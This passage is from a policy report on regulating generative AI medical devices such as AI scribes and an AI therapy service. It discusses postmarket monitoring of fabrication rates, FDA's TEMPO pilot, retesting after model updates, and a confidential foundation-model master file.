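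The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which do not update themselves, carry less risk and may need no monitoring after sale. This argument is reasonable for software that measures a tumour but weak for an AI scribe, because a locked model can keep fabricating for years, and the clinicians reading its drafts can become less careful over time.

Hospitals and surgeons said that manufacturers should do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association said monitoring was needed because of hallucinations and drift, and it wanted FDA to add AI-specific risks to its adverse event reporting. It also noted that small rural hospitals may not have the staff to monitor products themselves. Dr Thomas Maddox had made a similar point to FDA's committee in 2024, adding that heavy requirements could widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals.

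The sample sizes support the hospitals' position. A vendor can check the overall rate by listening to 133 hours of recordings, while 1,000 small clinics doing the same check separately would need 133,000 hours in total. The vendor can also fix the product. But a company that pays for its own monitoring benefits from a low count of fabrications, so the reviewers should be independent of the company, as FDA's paper suggests for clinicians who review samples. Clinics still have to supply the recordings and report what they notice.

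The hospitals' association asked FDA to focus on devices for diagnosis and treatment and to leave out clinical decision support and administrative tools. That would exclude most AI scribes, even though hospitals use them heavily and they fabricate content.

Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes concentrating on AI devices whose output is unpredictable and which could cause meaningful harm, and relying on existing safety processes for the rest. Reviewers' time is scarce, so some rationing is unavoidable. A scribe's output is certainly unpredictable, but nobody has measured how much harm scribes do, and a scheme that requires evidence of harm before monitoring begins could leave them out indefinitely.

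FDA hasn't settled how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, a question that Arnold & Porter notes is raised in the discussion paper. FDA official Sonja Fulmer told the 2024 meeting that, of the parties involved, only device manufacturers are within the agency's purview. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expects FDA to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

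### Less evidence before sale for more after it

In its paper, FDA considers whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards.

No premarket test can cover everything a generative device might produce, so some faults will appear only in use. Relying on monitoring to deal with these faults assumes that it will find them, that the manufacturer will correct them quickly, and that the harm done in the meantime will be tolerable. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the product and on how well the monitoring is designed.

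Innolitics, the most enthusiastic supporter of trading premarket study for postmarket monitoring, proposed the idea at FDA's 2024 meeting. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues as the product changes, and the company can pay for it from sales. Innolitics's own clients would benefit from this trade, but its concern about cost is valid.

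Similarly, the American Hospital Association has suggested that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, could streamline clearance, according to the trade magazine 24x7. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, wants FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get otherwise (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). This is a good argument for accepting uncertainty about a therapy service if the alternative is a six-month wait. It hardly applies to a scribe, because without one the patient still sees the same GP, who types the note.

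Reviewing 800 notes gives an equally precise estimate of the fabrication rate before or after launch. A review after launch tells the manufacturer more about real clinics, but patients' care depends on those notes while the review goes on. Suppose the review takes 20 working days and finds serious fabrications in 2% of notes. If the manufacturer launched with 1,000 clinicians who each use the scribe 25 times a day, the scribe would produce 10,000 notes with serious fabrications before the review ended. With 20 clinicians, it would produce 200, and reviewers would still have plenty of notes to sample from.

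A small launch therefore makes the trade much more attractive. Steven Posnack, a US health technology official on the committee, proposed a "prescale" phase of this kind between premarket testing and national deployment. FDA could require a manufacturer to report the results of each stage before expanding.

Critics doubt that problems found after sale lead to prompt action. The consumer group Public Citizen gave an FDA committee the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Data from the COVID-19 epidemic showed that these devices often misread patients with dark skin, yet the group said their performance standard had still not been fully fixed. It concluded that manufacturers should run strong and diverse clinical trials. Its representative, Dr Robert Steinbrook, had argued in 2024 that some generative devices should start in class III unless there is reason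 to move them down.

Dreyer told the committee that many cleared AI devices lack sufficient oversight in use. If he is right, it is risky to require less premarket evidence on the promise that manufacturers and hospitals will monitor new devices well. FDA would need to make monitoring a condition of sale, set a date by which the company must report, and specify a result that would oblige it to stop selling the device.

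### Does FDA have the power?

FDA's discussion paper leaves open how to detect fabrication after a product is in use. Lenz thinks the paper's premarket ideas fit the agency's existing processes, but that the agency may need new powers to carry out the monitoring ideas. Under the current quality rules, a manufacturer has to verify a released product again when it changes the design. A generative device can perform differently even if its manufacturer hasn't changed the design, so the rules may never require the manufacturer to verify it again.

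FDA can already write monitoring into the special controls for a type of device when it grants a De Novo request. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, told the 2024 committee that the agency had used special controls to require a plan for measuring the performance of sepsis-prediction software after sale, and that it could create tailored controls for generative devices too. FDA can also order surveillance of certain class II and III devices, chiefly those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences.

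Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance lets manufacturers fill some gaps in premarket evidence with data collected later, though in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. That guidance covers De Novo requests and premarket approval, but it is less clear how a promise of future monitoring would help a 510(k) applicant show equivalence to an existing product. Longhurst asked the 2024 committee to consider whether the 510(k) is adequate for AI and whether FDA needs more authority over surveillance.

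### TEMPO and an AI therapist

FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets selected companies offer unauthorised digital devices to patients while collecting data on how well the devices work. The patients are in ACCESS, a Medicare scheme that pays providers for managing long-term conditions and ties the payment to results. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

FDA (2025) announced the pilot in December 2025. Its legal mechanism is enforcement discretion. A company can ask the agency not to enforce its requirements for authorisation, as well as its rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review. FDA decides with each company which requirements to set aside.

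The pilot partly avoids the problem of legal authority. FDA may lack the power to order elaborate monitoring of a cleared product, but a company in the pilot has agreed to collect data, and FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion if the company doesn't do so.

In its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, FDA says it expects to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, which include diabetes and related conditions, chronic pain, and depression or anxiety. The pilot excludes devices that could pose a serious risk. Applicants may have to supply safety data, a plan to limit risks and collect performance data, goals for patient outcomes, and a schedule of interim reports, perhaps every six months. FDA expects manufacturers to apply for authorisation eventually, using the data they have gathered.

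The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Staying on TEMPO* that FDA has not specified how much evidence a company needs to join TEMPO, its digital device pilot, or what level of risk it considers serious. Dexcom joined in late July 2026, and three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

One participant in the FDA pilot is Limbic, whose product Unpacked gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, including landline. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that an AI voice agent holds scheduled 20-minute sessions with Medicare patients who have clinically significant depression or anxiety. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews progress and session content, receives safety alerts in real time and can take over. Innolitics believes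 Unpacked is the first generative device to do substantial clinical work in the US with FDA's explicit knowledge under such a pilot.

Limbic justifies the pilot by arguing that existing rules predate generative AI and that there are too few therapists. The company also brought more evidence than the pilot strictly requires. Innolitics counts seven peer-reviewed papers from Limbic, including a randomised, double-blind evaluation of its therapy agents in Nature Medicine in March 2026. Innolitics adds that the other three participants have published little about the design of their studies.

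FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot are effective for the uses being tested. A patient who hears that a service is part of an FDA programme could easily assume that FDA has.

A therapy agent can fabricate in ways that resemble a scribe's errors. It might remind a patient of something she never said, which could upset her, but she would notice the mistake. A session summary that reads "denies thoughts of self-harm" when the agent never asked would be more dangerous. If Unpacked produces session summaries, the supervising clinician may rely on them, and that phrase is as routine in mental health notes as "no radiation to arm or jaw" is in notes about chest pain.

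The clinician could find the error by listening to the session. But Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says the service can support far more patients because its growth depends less on clinicians. A clinician with 100 patients who each have one session a week would need 33 hours a week to hear every session, so she will presumably read summaries, respond to alerts and listen to very little.

A phone service is well suited to automated checking because everything the patient and the agent say passes through the software. Limbic could compare every summary with its session, have independent clinicians check some of the flagged ones, and report the rate of false statements to FDA. The pilot's terms don't single out fabrication, but a company could include it in its plan for performance data.

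Symptom data alone would not reveal fabrication. A false "denies thoughts of self-harm" in a summary has no effect on the average depression score of several thousand patients. The scores may also make the product look better than it is, since people often start treatment when they feel worst and many improve anyway. FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical analysis plan, but a company might provide both without using a comparison group. If Limbic applies for authorisation, FDA's reviewers would learn more about fabrication from 800 session summaries checked against the calls than from another year of average scores.

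## What happens when the underlying model changes

Checking 800 session summaries against the calls gives a fabrication rate for the model that wrote them. If the developer replaces that model the following month, the rate is for a model no longer in use.

Suppose a small company sells a scribe that drafts notes and warns the GP when a patient may be having a heart attack. The warning supports an urgent decision, so the scribe is a medical device in the US, the EU and Britain. The scribe runs on a large AI developer's language model, which the company pays to use over the internet.

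Before launch, the company tested the scribe on 300 recorded consultations. Reviewers found a serious fabrication in six of the notes (2%). The patient described a heart attack in 50 of the recordings, and the scribe missed it in two. The FDA authorised the device on that evidence. A year later, the developer of the underlying model announces that it will shut the model down in six months and offers a newer one.

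The company runs the newer model on the same recordings. The number of notes with a serious fabrication falls from six to three, but the number of heart attacks the scribe misses rises from two to five. This test is too small to show whether the product has become better or worse. If the two versions were equally good and never failed on the same recording, chance alone would produce each gap, or a wider one, about half the time.

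### Four kinds of change

The model is only one of the parts that somebody can alter.

| Change | Who can make it | What it could do to the chest pain note |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Model developer | Stops inventing the GTN spray but starts adding "stable angina" |
| New prompt | Device maker | Asks for shorter notes, and the father's heart attack disappears |
| New retrieval source | Device maker, or the hospital whose records the scribe reads | Brings back the statin he gave up in the spring |
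| New safety filter | Either company | Blocks advice about drugs and deletes his ramipril with it |

Hall Render adds two more from FDA's discussion paper: the user interface and the orchestration logic (the code that controls what runs and in what order). A new interface can matter even if every draft stays the same. If the "accept" button moves to the top of the screen, more GPs may press it before they finish reading the note.

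The best evidence on prompts and workflow comes from Asgari and colleagues, who found a wide gap between set-ups of the same model. One of the poor set-ups had the model list the facts before writing the note. That sounds like a precaution, so a developer could easily ship a change like it as an improvement.

Evidence on new model versions is weaker, because nobody seems to have repeated the sentence count on successive versions of one commercial scribe. Newer models are generally more capable, so most updates probably help. But an update can still do harm in a particular product, because the device maker wrote the prompt to suit the old model. If the old model tended to leave headings blank, the prompt may say "complete every section". A newer model that follows instructions more closely might then write up an examination that never took place.

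### Keeping the old version

The simplest protection is to lock the model version so the scribe keeps using the one the company tested. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a locked version and notice of changes with the model's developer. Hall Render suggests companies also look at audit rights, service commitments and contingency plans.

Even when the model version is fixed, the developer may change a safety filter that sits in front of it, so the contract needs to cover both. A fixed version also does not help once the developer shuts the model down. A company can avoid shutdowns by running a downloaded model on its own servers, but it then has to maintain the model, which will not improve or lose its existing faults unless the company changes it.

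A developer may forget to give notice of a change even if a contract requires it. According to Covington, FDA is asking what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to changes in another company's model. The nightly reruns that Innolitics proposed would be one such technical control.

Detecting a change is much easier than judging its effect. With the temperature set to zero, an AI scribe should produce nearly the same draft from the same recording every night. If one draft in 20 usually differs from the previous night's and suddenly 18 in 20 do, something has changed, and a computer can detect this without a doctor marking any notes. The company can then start the expensive work of comparing the notes with the recordings.

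Detecting a model change also matters legally because, as Lenz notes, only a design change triggers new verification. If the developer alters the model without telling anyone, the device maker has changed nothing and may not know there is anything to verify.

### Retesting against the first results

The FDA is considering whether the test a device passed before sale could serve as the baseline for later versions. Hall Render reports that the manufacturer would retest the same capabilities after a change to the model, prompt, retrieval or guardrails.

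Testing both versions on the same recordings makes the comparison more efficient, because only the recordings on which the versions differ help show which is better. Detecting a fall in serious fabrications from 2% to 1% takes 2,300 notes per version if the two versions fail independently, but about 800 recordings if the new version fails only where the old one also failed. The true figure is probably in between, since some consultations are hard for any model.

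The company has to run the old version before the developer shuts it down, and keep the drafts. It should run the old version twice, because two drafts of the same consultation can differ by chance. Unless the company knows how often that happens, it could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the update.

A fixed baseline also prevents gradual decline. Suppose the rule allowed each update to be up to one percentage point worse than the previous version. A scribe that started with serious fabrications in 2% of notes could pass every test and still have them in 7% after five updates. Comparing each version with the original results would stop this at the first or second update.

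The original recordings become less useful over time, however, because the company may overfit its prompt to them. The company should keep some recordings unused until the final check, and it will need new ones for the next update.

### What a change plan could cover

UpDoc's predetermined change control plan allows it to add insulin types and languages without a new application as long as the dose formula stays the same. An AI scribe has no such formula because the model writes the output.

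Hall Render sees a tension here because these plans depend on describing changes beforehand, and changes to generative systems are hard to describe fully. Some changes are easier to describe than others. A company can say in advance that it will update its guideline library each year, reword a prompt to stop the scribe from filling in examinations, or change a filter that it controls, and it can specify the test each change must pass.

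The company can list "the developer's next version" in its plan as a future change, but it doesn't know what that version will be like, so the plan would have to rely almost entirely on the tests. The tests would need to repeat the old measurements and also look for behaviour that the old version never showed, such as suggesting diagnoses. If the company wanted to keep the diagnoses as a feature, it would be changing the product's intended purpose, and a plan written for the old purpose would be a poor basis for that.

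The pass mark needs care too. Suppose the plan lets a new version miss no more than two of the 50 heart attacks, the same as the original. A scribe whose true miss rate is still 4% would fail that test about a third of the time, while one whose rate had risen to 10% would pass about one time in nine. With 500 heart attack recordings and a limit of 30 misses, each of these mistakes would happen about 1% of the time or less. Collecting 500 recordings would be difficult, so the company would probably need actors or synthetic cases for most of them.

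A rule that the new version must not be "significantly worse" would be even weaker. The newer model in the example would pass, because the increase from two missed heart attacks to five is not statistically significant.

FDA has not decided which changes should need its approval. According to Arnold & Porter, the options it is considering range from having the manufacturer record the change in its own quality system to requiring authorisation before the change goes live. It would be sensible to base the requirement on how much harm a change could cause. The manufacturer could record a reworded heading in a referral letter itself, while a new model behind a heart attack warning should get outside review unless an agreed plan covers it.

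### A confidential file on the foundation model

Device makers and FDA may both know very little about the model a device depends on. FDA has suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without needing to see its contents.

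Hall Render lists what the file could include:

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- supported uses, known limitations and the ways it fails
- results on healthcare benchmarks, including results for subgroups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

In a 2024 consultation with Innolitics, FDA staff suggested using the agency's existing device master file programme for a foundation model, according to the minutes. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the idea with drug regulation, where a company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug makers who buy them, but FDA still needs to know the ingredients.

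The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but it works less well for what a reviewer can learn from the file. A capsule is a small and stable part of a drug, whereas the language model writes the whole note and its developer may replace it every few months. A reviewer would also learn little about fabrication from the list of ingredients, because the device maker's prompt and workflow can greatly change the fabrication rate.

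This is a good reason not to treat the file as authorisation. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting one would not authorise any intended use, and that device makers would still have to show independently that their products are safe and effective. The file could save several companies from answering the same questions about one model, and it might help reviewers find known weaknesses, such as poor results with certain accents.

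The commitment about updates is the most useful item for the company in the example. But because that commitment is made to FDA in confidence, the company would not learn from it that its model is about to be discontinued. It would still need a contract that requires notice. The file would also need to identify the exact model version it describes, or an application could refer to information about the wrong model.

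Model developers may see little reason to take part. FDA, in a question quoted by Innolitics, mentions their "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are presumably a small part of a large developer's sales, and details of training data and failures are commercially sensitive. Keeping old versions running also costs money. In return, developers get no authorisation that they could advertise. Innolitics thinks a developer could use such disclosures to attract device makers, who would find it easier to get through review. That might persuade a developer with a healthcare business, but FDA has little power to compel the others because they are not device manufacturers.

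Vaidya reports that healthcare providers, in comments to FDA, argued for making technology companies responsible. That argument is harder to apply to a scribe built on someone else's model, because the knowledge needed to evaluate the scribe is split between two companies. The device maker knows the prompt and the clinic, while the model's developer knows the training and the date of the next update. Making the device maker answerable for both parts is fair to clinicians, but it works only if the developer gives the device maker enough information to evaluate the scribe.

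### Where the replacement would need a new review

In the US, the company's safest course is to take the results to FDA before switching models, unless its authorisation includes a plan that covers new models and the scribe passes the agreed tests. The rise in missed heart attacks could be chance, but it concerns the function that made the scribe a medical device. FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc. A review that quick would leave the company about three months of the developer's notice period to adapt its prompt, test the new version and have the notes marked. If the new model failed, the company would have little time to try another.

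If the company removed the warning and sold only a summarising scribe, it could change the model every week without asking FDA.

In the EU, a scribe that gives heart attack warnings needs a certificate from a notified body. That body examined documents about the old model, so the company would be unwise to rely on the certificate without showing the body the new model's results. The date of the switch could also matter, because a device already on sale would come under the AI Act's high-risk duties if its design changed significantly after August 2028. Replacing the model that writes every note looks like a significant change, although a minor update from the same developer might not be. If the developer shut down the old model in 2029, the scribe could therefore come under those duties because of another company's decision. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old model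 for as long as they can.

If the Commission's proposed change to Rule 11 takes effect, products that move to class I will have no outside check on later versions either. A product that warns of heart attacks might stay in a higher class because of the harm a missed case can do.

If the company sells the scribe in Britain with a CE mark, the same notified body would do any outside review of the new model. Retesting could also affect the scribe's intended purpose there, because if the company finds "stable angina" in a tenth of the new drafts and launches anyway, it can't easily call those diagnoses unintended.

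The staged authorisation that Britain's national commission recommended may suit model replacements well. The company could run the new version in a few practices while the others kept the old one, provided the model's developer had not yet shut the old one down. Britain has not yet made staged authorisation law. UK and US officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

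Most British AI scribes only summarise, so a new model needs no device review. The supplier's clinical safety case should still describe the product doctors are using. If a practice's contract doesn't cover model updates, the practice may learn about a new model only when its notes start to read differently.
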